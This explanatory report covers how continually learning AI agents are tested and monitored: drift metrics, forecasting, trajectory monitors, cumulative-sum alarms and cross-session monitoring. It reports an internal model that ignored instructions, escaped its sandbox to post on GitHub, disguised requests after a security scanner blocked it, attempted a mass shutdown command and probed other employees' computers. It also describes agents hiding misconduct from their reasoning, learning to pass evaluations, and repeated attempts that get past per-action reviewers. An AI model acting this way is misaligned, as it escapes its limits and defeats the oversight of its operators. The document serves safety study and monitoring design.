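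People also have to check the results. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, launches about 1,000 runs to measure one model's abilities, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The runs should in theory finish in a day, but the process takes at least one to two weeks because equipment and tasks break and several people review runs in which the model may have cheated. Many safety scenarios are much shorter than METR's tasks, but people still have to read suspicious results.

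The company could test a random sample instead. If it tests 3,000 of the million agents and all of them pass, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% would fail. This takes three million runs a week, which a large company could afford. But there could still be up to about 1,000 failing agents, and the company wouldn't know which customers have them.

A cheap first check could help decide which agents need a full test. *RADE* (2026), a framework for managing risk in language-model systems, recommends testing each update on a fixed set of old requests and a fresh set of new ones. It then calculates how often the outcome changes:

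D(t, t+1) = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here g_t(x) is the type of outcome that version t chooses for request x, such as answering, refusing or asking a person. If 10 of 500 old requests get a different type of outcome after an update, D is 2%, and a reviewer can read those ten. D isn't a failure rate, because a change may be an improvement. It also doesn't measure changes in the content of answers, so an assistant that switched from correct to dangerous medical advice would score zero.

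Comparing each version only with the one before it can also hide a slow decline. A weekly D of 1% could add up to as much as 52% over a year, or to almost nothing if later changes undo earlier ones. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving software that receives repeated weight updates, avoids this problem by scoring each update against the original checkpoint. It also counts the cases that got worse, since the average can improve even when some cases decline. It repeats the training with a different random seed because researchers otherwise can't tell whether a decline came from the order of the lessons or from chance.

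A retest should also evaluate the update together with the memory, tools and workflows that the agent will use, as *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends.

The customer may not know when to retest. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that model suppliers can change weights and safety policies without telling the businesses that build on their models. A business could then find that its agent refuses requests it used to accept, even though the agent has learned nothing. The paper proposes automated tests that block a new model until it meets the business's own standards.

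### Testing the path

Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to test a general-purpose system again after every change. Instead, they would map the behaviour it could develop and forecast where a particular copy is heading. Their proposal works roughly as follows:

1. Evaluators build a sandbox, a controlled environment in which an agent can live through a long simulated history. They may write the events in advance, including attacks, or simulate users who react to what the agent does. If the agent will choose its own activities after release, it should do so in the sandbox too.
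2. The agent learns from this history by every means it will have in real use, including its context, its memory and any weight updates. It gets feedback from fixed rules, from real or simulated people, or from its own reflections.
3. At intervals the evaluators suspend learning and measure what the agent can do and what it tends to do.
4. They repeat this with many histories to estimate how often ordinary use leads to bad behaviour, how easily an attacker could cause it, and whether any ability keeps growing without limit.
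5. They use the results to train a forecaster. Each training example contains the agent's state at one moment, its later interactions and its measured behaviour after them.
6. After release, the forecaster estimates how each agent will change and how uncertain that estimate is.

In the notation for behavioural profiles, the forecaster learns a function f such that

predicted b at session s + h = f(state at session s, interactions from s to s + h)

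where h is how far ahead it looks. The second input is awkward because nobody knows the future interactions, and the agent partly causes them.

For the refund agent, evaluators could simulate 500 shops with different customers and pause learning every ten rounds to test each agent on the same refund requests. If agents that get a high rating for an unreasonable refund usually become too generous soon afterwards, the forecaster could learn that pattern. It could then warn a real shop after the first such rating, before the agent's behaviour gets worse.

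*Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) warned that undesirable changes can go undetected when researchers test a learning system too rarely. It described a "stability gap", in which a network's performance on old tasks drops sharply when it begins a new one, then recovers. A tester who checks only at the end of each task would miss the drop, even though a deployed agent would have been serving customers during it. More frequent tests take more computing time, so evaluators have to choose between observing the system more closely and testing a larger number of histories.

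### Why the forecasts may fail

Pacchiardi and colleagues take two possible obstacles from dynamical systems, the branch of mathematics that studies how things change over time.

One difficulty is sensitivity to small differences, which is also why nobody can forecast the weather months ahead. An agent that learns from a cancelled flight may write "avoid Frankfurt" or "allow at least 90 minutes between flights". The choice may depend on one word in the customer's complaint, but it affects which flights the agent books next, what feedback it gets and what it writes after that. If the difference between two almost identical agents doubles every week, measuring their starting states a thousand times more precisely extends a useful forecast by only about ten weeks, since 2^10 is roughly 1,000.

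The other obstacle is that an agent may have several possible end states, which mathematicians call attractors. Suppose one shop's agent settles into approving most refunds, another's settles into refusing them, and each keeps finding past decisions in its memory that support its habit. Evaluators could watch the strict agent for years and learn nothing about the generous one. If 2% of histories lead to a harmful end state, evaluators who run 100 random histories have a 13% chance of missing it. If the simulated customers never ask for unreasonable refunds, the evaluators will probably miss it however many histories they run.

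A system can have either problem without the other. One example can show that a problem exists, but no number of histories in which the agent behaves well can fully prove that it doesn't. Developers might lessen the problems by choosing learning methods that shrink differences. For instance, if each update halved the gap between two agents with the same experiences, ten updates would reduce it to less than a thousandth of its original size.

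The evidence so far suggests that some broad changes may be predictable even if the details are not. When Zhao and colleagues let agents keep learning on imitation websites, all seven models became less safe, and none returned to its initial level, though the speed and smoothness of the decline varied. A forecaster might predict that such agents will become less careful, but not which request one of them will wrongly accept. That would help a developer decide how much to test, but it wouldn't protect the person who makes that request.

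### Is all of this necessary?

Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that existing monitors, such as output filters, can still catch clearly harmful output but may miss new tendencies or notice them too late. The refund agent supports their argument, because each refund looks like ordinary customer service and only the pattern is wrong.

Another objection is that testers already do this when they attack or retrain a model before release to find out how badly it could behave. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that the aim is similar, but say current tests don't account for what is known about how people will use a particular system. This answer seems fair, though it suggests that their proposal extends existing practice more than it replaces it.

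Some researchers would borrow methods from older work on systems that learn one task after another. Researchers can test those systems on every task after each step because the list of tasks is short, but a general assistant that learns separately from each user has no such list.

A harder objection is that companies and users already build agents too varied for anyone to test in advance. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that this needs further work, including studying how agents change. The hardest objection is that every useful general-purpose learner might be chaotic and have many end states. They reply that nobody can know without collecting the evidence. That is a good reason to run the experiments, but they could show that long-range forecasts don't work. Developers would then have to rely on limits to what an agent can learn.

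### Building a believable past

To test how an agent behaves after six months, a tester needs an agent with six months of memories. Developers can easily fill a memory with invented notes, but Mallen, who warned about the spread of influence-seeking values, doubts that they can reproduce the long chains of cause and effect in a real one. For example, a health assistant might suggest morning runs in March. The user hurts a knee, and the assistant blames the shoes and later notes that new ones solved the problem. In June, it ignores a complaint about pain because of that note. Unrelated notes about exercise, however many, would not produce this mistake.

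An agent's existing memories can change a test's result considerably. In *MemoryDojo*, ordinary conversations made agents more resistant to planted text, while memories of harmless tasks made the agents that Zhao and colleagues tested more willing to carry out harmful requests. Testers therefore can't correct for an artificial memory by assuming it always biases results in the same direction.

Replaying a real user's history has a different weakness, because the recorded user can't react to the new agent. If the agent recommends swimming instead of running, the recording still contains the knee injury. *ContinualDrive* deals with the same problem in driving, where a plan can look good against recorded traffic but fail when the car carries it out. Simulated users can react, but testers then have to show that these users react as real people do. Testers can simulate six months of messages in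 a few hours, but they can't learn that quickly whether a real person's knee would have healed.

Long histories also require many tasks. At 50 tasks a day, six months comes to about 9,000 tasks, so 3,000 separate histories would require 27 million tasks before testing began. A developer can reduce this number by copying an agent after three months and giving each copy different tasks from then on, but the copies share a past, so they are not 3,000 independent samples.

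Agents already in use have the most realistic memories. With users' permission, a company could copy some of these agents and test the copies. It would not have to invent a past for them, but it would be examining people's private histories, and it would learn about six-month-old agents only after some customers had used one for six months. Companies can also build tests from incidents with real agents, as OpenAI does.

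### When an agent learns from its tests

If an agent keeps learning during a test, the test becomes part of its experience. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that continuous evaluation could teach a model to pass evaluations rather than to be safe. A model might learn that formal questions and systematic probing usually come from testers, and behave more cautiously when it encounters either.

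The simplest way to keep an agent from remembering a test is to copy the agent, turn off learning in the copy, test the copy and then delete it. Pacchiardi and colleagues also suspend learning for their measurements, but their agents have to learn during the simulated history. An agent that recognises the simulation may explore and learn differently there. Deleting the copy also doesn't stop the working agent from learning about tests elsewhere, for example by reading published research.

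Developers can also accidentally train an agent to pass a test by using the results to choose which updates to keep. Suppose an unsafe update makes an agent fail 5% of the time and the test contains 100 scenarios. Such an update has a 0.6% chance of passing every scenario by luck. If an automated process tries 500 of these updates, the chance that at least one passes is about 95%, even though the agent never sees its scores. This is one reason *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* argues that developers must evaluate an updated agent separately from the scores they used to select it.

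Judging a whole sequence of actions can create its own bad incentives. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) considers the objection that agents may learn to produce long plans and staged corrections because reviewers like them. It recommends that evaluators create a real fault, check whether the agent repairs it, and give no credit for claims to be careful. This is good advice, though an agent can still learn to repair only the kinds of fault that testers usually create.

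### Checking the mechanism inside

Testers might avoid some of these problems by examining a model's internal workings. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares ordinary evaluation to a driving test for a car that rebuilds its own engine afterwards. It suggests that researchers identify the internal features that make a model refuse harmful requests, then check after each update whether those features still work.

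If 50 features implement refusal, a computer can check those features much faster than testers can try every possible request. It could run the check on every batch of updates and might detect damage to the features while the model still passes most behavioural tests.

The number 50 is only an example, and the method isn't ready. Researchers mostly study the internal features of a fixed model and lack mature tools for tracking those features as the model learns. The check could also miss a failure if a feature survives but new learning stops it from affecting the answer. It could raise a false alarm if an update moves refusal to a different part of the network.

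The proposal also concerns changes in weights, which don't occur in agents that learn only through notes. SE-Agent, for instance, became much less likely to refuse while its model's weights stayed the same. To catch such a decline, researchers would have to load the agent's notes, give it a harmful request and see whether the refusal features still become active. They would again need a selection of requests, which would lose some of the promised saving.

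### The long tests that exist

Few experiments follow an agent's safety through many rounds of learning. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* draws on 683 papers and still finds little evidence about what happens when an agent resumes learning after a repair. Testers often check only whether a defence blocked an attack, although the harmful lesson may survive elsewhere in the agent's notes. A repair is harder to verify than an attack, which only has to succeed once, because researchers have to check every place where the lesson might resurface.

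*DoppelVet* (2026) tests an agent through ten rounds of self-updating. It compares each candidate update with an alternative before the agent keeps it, because the agent's own checks can fail to distinguish two updates that differ in safety. With this comparison, the share of runs in which safety declined at some point fell from 30.39% to 0.43%, and no run ended with a decline. Ten updates is a short history, though, for an agent that may write several notes a day.

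Das and colleagues designed SEABench to test whether an agent's updates affect unrelated work. For example, after an agent revises one of its skills while solving a maths problem, the test might check how it handles a calendar invitation. This is useful because a developer who retests only the kind of task that prompted an update would miss such effects. However, each test covers a few tasks rather than months of use.

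### Time horizons and the limits of measurement

The best-known measurements of long AI tasks come from METR, and people often misread them as measurements of how long an agent can run. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. An agent usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person. METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

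P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. METR (2026) calculated that they doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers a computer can check, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

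METR added the harder tasks because its old ones no longer separated the best models. Its January 2026 suite had 228 tasks, but only 31 took a person eight hours or more. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimates also became more sensitive to choices in the analysis. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, the estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%, while those for older models changed less. By May 2026, METR's page described measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

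Longer tasks solve this only for a while. If the current trend continues, a 27-hour horizon will grow to about 270 hours within a year, or nearly seven working weeks. Timing one skilled person on 100 tasks of that length would take more than 13 years of full-time work. METR already relies on estimates for some tasks that nobody has reliably timed.

Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This means that a time horizon that doubles at a steady rate need not reflect steady progress in ability.

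Even a perfectly accurate measure of an agent's time horizon wouldn't show how the agent changes with experience. METR's tasks are self-contained, and METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task. An assistant that spends a year on ten-minute errands has never done a long task in METR's sense, but it may have saved thousands of notes. A model with a 27-hour horizon may do excellent work on a new project and still become less careful after six months with one customer.

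Success also varies with the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of internal research tasks lasting two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% that involved writing code for running models. These rates are well below what a 27-hour horizon might suggest, partly because real projects depend on context that a self-contained test leaves out.

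Progress is hardest to measure where no computer can check the answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, while models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". A company with a million different agents would need AI to write most of the tests for them, and for now people would still have to check whether those tests measure anything worth knowing.

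## Monitoring sequences of actions

Tests before release can't cover every way a learning agent may change, so developers also monitor agents while they work. Most automated safeguards judge one action at a time. But an agent that works for days can take many actions that are each acceptable but together lead to something its user wouldn't have approved, as OpenAI found with one of its models in 2026.

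### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was built to work alone for very long periods and that disproved a famous conjecture in geometry, Erdős's unit distance conjecture. OpenAI gave the model to a limited number of staff, under monitoring, and it misbehaved in ways that the tests before deployment had missed. Earlier models usually gave up and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

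In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. It had been told to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat program, but it instead followed the benchmark's rules, which call for submitting results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It spent about an hour finding a way out of the sandbox that should have stopped it. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. One came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which had read the submission and built on it.

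In another case, the model found that other systems had private solutions to its problem and tried to obtain them. A security scanner blocked the first attempt, so the model disguised the next one. Its reasoning and its comments to the user both openly described working around the scanner. Anyone reading the whole session would have understood what was happening, but the scanner checked only one action at a time.

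OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It trained the model to remember its instructions in long sessions, since its models had been getting worse at this as sessions grew. It also added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and gave users better tools for inspecting a session. The company then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

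The label "low severity" seems too mild for some of these misses. In one, the model issued a command to shut down every program it had permission to shut down on that machine, and the command failed only because it timed out. In another, the model had no good reason to explore the computers assigned to its user but did so anyway, and it also tried and failed to enter computers that belonged to other employees.

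OpenAI did not publish the number of replayed cases, the share of bad actions that the monitor caught, or how often it interrupted harmless work. Readers need these figures together to judge the monitor, because one that flagged everything would catch every bad action but be useless. The company says it made the first version deliberately conservative and has since tuned the system to interrupt less, so both rates may have changed since the replay.

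The replay was also an easy test, since OpenAI had designed the safeguards after studying failures like these. And the model didn't always attempt the same bad action the second time, so some of the improvement could be luck.

Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, accepts that a company can make progress if it uses incidents to find the underlying problem. He warns that if it only patches each new symptom, it leaves a serious danger that will surface later. The monitor is this kind of patch. The memory training comes closer to addressing a cause, though it wouldn't help with a model that remembers an instruction but disregards it.

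A monitor also protects only the work it is connected to. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, the July attack on Hugging Face began in internal cybersecurity tests where the company's misalignment monitors weren't running.

### How a trajectory monitor works

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a relatively simple check, in which a second agent approves or refuses actions when Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, tries to act outside its sandbox. In the paper's illustration, Codex takes 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and 720 go to the reviewer. The reviewer refuses seven. Codex finds a safer method in four of those cases and stops to ask the user in the other three.

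Reviewing each action separately works well when a single action is plainly dangerous, but less well against an agent that makes many attempts. Suppose a reviewer stops 90% of harmful actions and an agent tries 20 different routes to the same forbidden result. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. A monitor that reads the whole sequence has an easier task, because it can detect that the agent has been refused several times and is still trying.

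According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's earlier monitor for internal coding agents received the entire conversation, including the instructions, the model's written reasoning (its "chain of thought"), and every tool call and result. If an agent runs for weeks, such a record soon becomes too long for a monitor to read at once. At 1,000 actions a day and 500 tokens per action, it would fill even a two-million-token context in four days.

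A common solution is a running summary. *Stress Testing Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Against Covert Misalignment* (2026) includes a monitor that works through a long session in fixed-size pieces. At each step, the monitor receives the user's original request, its own summary of the session so far, and the next piece of the record. It then scores how suspicious the agent's behaviour has been up to that point and writes a new summary for the next step.

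The summary can lose important details, just as agents' own notes often leave out the conditions under which a lesson applied. If it shortens "the agent failed to reach GitHub and is looking for another way" to "the agent is working on its submission", the next piece of the record will look innocent. Keeping the user's request word for word preserves the most important information. This is harder with an always-on agent, whose user may have added, changed and withdrawn instructions for months. The monitor then needs a current list of what the user has allowed and forbidden, and somebody has to keep it accurate.

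Other designs rely less on a language model's judgement. In *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026), the monitor turns a coding agent's history into a list of problem-solving phases and a graph, with actions as points and arrows showing their order. After the agent chooses an action, but before the action runs, fixed rules check the updated graph for signs of drift. If they find any, a separate adviser suggests a correction. Such rules always give the same result for the same input and take little compute, but they detect only patterns that someone has defined.

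Monitors usually express the comparison with the user's wishes as a number. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) has a monitor rate a planned sequence of steps from 0 to 100, with 50 meaning it has no idea, and tells it to look for problems even if each step seems reasonable. Judging a finished record helps an investigation but comes too late to prevent the actions it contains. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) therefore estimates how far an agent has departed from its goal as the record grows.

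### From a suspicion to a pause

Reading everything carefully is expensive, so OpenAI now uses a series of checks that become slower and more thorough. The company set these out in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains the layers:

1. Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. They are meant to flag too much rather than too little, and a random 5% of what they pass goes on to the next layer anyway.
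2. A reviewing model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
3. If the reviewer is suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. It can read the agent's earlier history and run code in isolation to examine the evidence.
4. For sensitive work, another investigator compares the transcript with outside evidence such as network logs, and decides whether to alert a person.

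Internal Codex sessions and the most advanced training runs skip the first layer. The reviewing model checks them at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. Checking at summaries is sensible because an agent can lose track of an instruction when it summarises. OpenAI is also moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, because a single turn can now last for hours.

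The response to a flag depends on where the agent is running. In the system OpenAI built for its long-running model, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the evidence and may let the work continue. For research inside the company, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a stricter rule. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. Putting the burden of proof on continuing seems right when an agent may be breaking into something. OpenAI estimates that all this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the monitored models.

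There is some evidence that monitoring sequences of actions works. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident, and its new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This was the company's own reconstruction of an incident it had already studied, so a real case in September is more convincing. A model in training reached the internet from a supposedly isolated environment. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later.

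Fifteen minutes is fast for an investigation, but an agent can send an email in a second. This kind of monitor limits how long an agent continues on a bad course, but developers still need checks on single irreversible actions.

Agents that learn may also learn from alarms to hide their misconduct. When training penalises models for reasoning that reveals misconduct, they can keep cheating but leave it out of their written reasoning, as OpenAI has observed. The company therefore leaves a model's reward unchanged when a monitor flags it. An agent with persistent memory can also learn from alarms by saving notes. If its session pauses after it mentions a workaround, it may save the note "don't mention workarounds", and no change to training rewards would prevent that. A developer could keep alarms out of the agent's memory, but then the agent couldn't learn from justified alarms either.

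### Adding up weak evidence

A single flag is often weak evidence of a problem. Suppose a monitor flags 1% of a health assistant's actions, mostly by mistake, when the assistant is behaving normally. If the rate rises to 3%, something has probably changed, even though 97% of actions still look fine.

Checking the rate every day with an ordinary statistical test doesn't work for long. A test at the usual 5% level gives a false alarm on 5% of days when nothing has changed. Over 100 independent days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. The developer could use a much stricter daily test, but it would miss small changes. And because the agent's stream has no set end, there is no fixed number of days to divide the allowed chance of a false alarm among.

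The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 and factories have long used for quality control, is better suited to an endless stream. It keeps a running score:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + log-likelihood ratio)

The score starts at zero. The log-likelihood ratio measures how much better the latest observation fits the hypothesis that something has changed than the hypothesis that all is normal. In this example, a flag is three times as likely after the change, so it adds ln(0.03/0.01), or about 1.10. An action without a flag is slightly less likely after the change, so it adds ln(0.97/0.99), or about −0.02. The alarm goes off when the score reaches a threshold, say 5.

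About 54 clean actions cancel one flag. When the assistant behaves normally, flags arrive about 100 actions apart, so the score usually returns to zero before the next one. After the change, they arrive about 33 actions apart, so the score climbs. Five flags in quick succession are enough to set off the alarm.

The average gain per action after the change is

0.03 × 1.10 − 0.97 × 0.02 ≈ 0.013

so simple division gives roughly 380 actions to reach a score of 5. The true average is nearer 340, mainly because the score can't fall below zero. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses the test to detect when a model's reasoning moves from uncertainty to confidence, points out why the zero is there. The score always equals the largest total of evidence over every possible starting point for the change, so the monitor doesn't need to know when the change began,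 and months of good behaviour don't earn the agent any credit that it could use up later.

The threshold sets the balance between speed and false alarms.

| Threshold | Average actions before it detects a rise from 1% to 3% | Average actions between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 340 | over 20,000 |
| 10 | about 720 | over 3 million |

Doubling the threshold roughly doubles the delay but makes false alarms about 150 times rarer. If the assistant takes 100 actions a day, a threshold of 5 catches the change in three or four days, with about a one-in-three chance of a false alarm over 100 days. A threshold of 10 catches it in about a week, and the chance of a false alarm over 100 days falls well below 1%. A company with a million such assistants would still get a few hundred false alarms a week at the higher threshold, compared with tens of thousands at the lower one.

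### Sequential tests on AI systems

Researchers have begun to apply these tests to AI. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that developers should watch released systems for sudden changes, because users, documents, tools and safety policies can all change after a model has passed its tests. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) runs a cumulative-sum test on several signals from a working agent, each scored by how surprising it is. Finding the cause of a failure is much harder than detecting it. The same paper cites earlier work in which automated methods identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the responsible step only 14.2% of the time.

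Scoring each action more accurately may help a monitor more than improving how it adds up the scores. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) measured how many tokens a model produces between starting to make things up and being detected. The best detector added up evidence over time, but this accounted for only about a quarter of its advantage over a simple baseline. Most of the rest came from a better score for each token. The study covers single answers, and adding up evidence probably matters more when monitoring an agent over months, where each piece of evidence is weaker and there is far more of it.

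The calculation for the health assistant assumes that flags are independent, but in practice they cluster. An assistant that spends an afternoon on a user's medication might be flagged ten times for one harmless reason. The test would count these flags as ten separate pieces of evidence and raise a false alarm. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* recommends asking instead how surprising each observation is, given the earlier ones.

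Normal behaviour also differs between kinds of work. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gave software for self-driving cars a separate alarm threshold for each mode of operation. The separate thresholds detected problems sooner than a single threshold did, with no more false alarms. A personal agent could have one threshold for writing emails and another for editing code, though its modes may be harder to tell apart than a car's.

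A test tuned to one size of change can also be very slow to detect a smaller one. In the health assistant example, the score rises on average only if more than about 1.8% of actions are flagged. If the true rate goes from 1% to 1.5%, the score keeps falling back to zero, and the alarm goes off only after a chance cluster of flags, which takes thousands of actions on average. *Many Steps into One* (2026) notes that most analyses of badly tuned tests assume this doesn't happen. It could easily happen with an agent that changes gradually. A developer can run several tests at once, each tuned to a different size of change, though this produces some extra false alarms.

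None of these studies followed one agent's safety over months of use. The mathematics is old and reliable, but nobody seems to have published data on how often a real agent's flags cluster or how much its normal flag rate changes over time.

### Watching across sessions

Some problems are invisible within any one session. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Someone asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question has innocent uses, but together they may suggest a cyberattack.

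Connecting the two conversations requires keeping information about the first, but many businesses have contracts that forbid this. Under "zero data retention", an AI company deletes a customer's prompts and the model's answers once it has processed them. Banks, hospitals and law firms often need this for legal reasons.

When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it initially required data to be retained for 30 days, even for business customers. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, the company predicted that this requirement would be unpopular and could hurt its business, but called it essential for detecting attacks spread over several requests. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) adds that some of the misuse Anthropic had seen involved stolen customer credentials, which are hard to spot without watching traffic over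 time. Microsoft and others restricted their use of the models because of the requirement.

On August 19, OpenAI previewed a different approach, called Private Safety Processing. According to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), conversations stay either on the customer's own computers or on OpenAI's in encrypted form, with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related conversations. If they find one, OpenAI learns the type of activity and how serious it is, while the customer gets the full alert and can choose to share more.

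Two weeks later Anthropic moved in the same direction. After talking to more than 100 business customers, it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, 30-day retention remains the default for its most capable models, including Fable 5.2, while it phases in the new system. In the meantime, eligible customers can use the Fable models with no retention. For those customers, Anthropic has given up some of the monitoring it called essential, although it still checks live traffic.

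The dispute is now mainly about who holds the evidence. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia as saying that no system can detect patterns of behaviour over time without retaining some information. According to Gogia, in August Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case and the supplier to keep the alert.

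Leaving the investigation to the customer makes sense when an agent has gone wrong, because the customer is the likely victim, but less sense when the customer is the attacker or a thief is using the customer's account. OpenAI can still act on the alert, but only from a category and a severity rating, without seeing what happened. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* points out that the company hasn't explained how it will handle false positives. OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September but doesn't seem to have published one.

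*Improving Safety with Privacy*, by the OpenAI engineer Tetali, describes tools that could make such promises checkable. Confidential computing runs a program in protected memory that even the machine's owner can't read, and remote attestation lets an outsider confirm which program is running. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because the customer has agreed to a particular monitoring program, and the supplier will want to change it whenever attackers or agents change.

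The cumulative-sum test could reduce the conflict a little. It updates its score using only the previous score and the latest flag, so a company could follow an agent for a year while storing a single number. But if the company has deleted the conversations by the time the alarm goes off, nobody can check whether the flags behind it were mistakes.

Thirty days is also short compared with the life of an always-on agent. If an agent saves a false note in March and acts on it in June, a monitor's 30-day window will include the bad action but not the note that led to it.

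### Watching the memory

Monitoring the agent's memory is one way around that problem, because the note from March is still there in June. A useful log would show when the agent wrote each note, which document or conversation it came from, when the software retrieved it and what the agent did next. An investigator could then trace a strange payment in June back to an email in March. The log can be much smaller than a full transcript, but the notes may contain the most private facts in the system.

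Checks before storage miss many harmful notes, so *Many Steps into One* continues evaluating stored items after the agent starts using them and uses a cumulative-sum test to determine when to retire an item.

Suppose a travel agent's bookings normally go wrong 5% of the time, and a bad note raises this to 15% when the agent uses it. Each failure adds about 1.10 to the note's score and each success subtracts about 0.11, so by the same division the score reaches 5 after roughly 70 uses. That would take about three days if the agent used the note every hour, but more than a year if it used the note once a week.

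This kind of test also finds only notes that make tasks fail. An agent that forwards every invoice to a thief may still complete all its tasks. The refund agent that Shao and colleagues studied was getting better ratings, so a developer who tested for customer satisfaction would have kept the note that caused the trouble. Developers need a second score for each note, based on safety flags.

Shared memories are harder to monitor partly because the models that judge new entries make noisy decisions, as *Many Steps into One* notes. But they are also easier to monitor because evidence accumulates faster. If 1,000 agents each use the travel note once a week, the test gets the 70 uses it needs within a day. The company learns quickly that the note is bad, though it may already have affected many bookings.

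### Monitors tuned to an older version

All these methods compare an agent's actions with a baseline of normal behaviour, which developers have to measure on a particular version of the agent. When the agent changes, that baseline may no longer be valid.

Suppose the health assistant's test is tuned to detect a rise in the rate of flagged actions from 1% to 3%. If a harmless update makes the assistant wordier and the monitor mistakenly flags 2% of its actions, the test will raise a false alarm about every thousand actions. If an update instead lowers the normal rate to 0.5%, and the assistant then gets three times worse, the rate will be only 1.5%. That is too low for the score to climb, so a tripling that the test would once have caught in a few days could go unnoticed for a month.

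A new version may also be harder to monitor. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Gizmodo reports that OpenAI's tests found Astra's chain of thought substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Astra may well behave better, and OpenAI has other evidence that it does, but a model that behaved just as badly and revealed less of it would also receive fewer flags. The UK's AI Security Institute expects monitoring to keep getting harder, and its *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring methods could degrade as AI develops.

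The obvious remedy is to measure normal behaviour again after each update, but a personal agent may change again before the measurement is finished. Estimating a flag rate of about 1% to within 0.3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 4,000 actions. A model that millions of people share produces that many in minutes, but a personal agent that takes 100 actions a day needs six weeks. If the agent rewrites its notes daily, it never behaves the same way for that long.

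Frequent recalibration can also hide a slow decline, as can testing each version only against the last one. If the developer resets the baseline every month, an assistant whose flag rate grows by 10% each month will never look unusual, even though its rate triples within a year. A second test against the original baseline would catch this, but it would give more false alarms as the agent legitimately changes.

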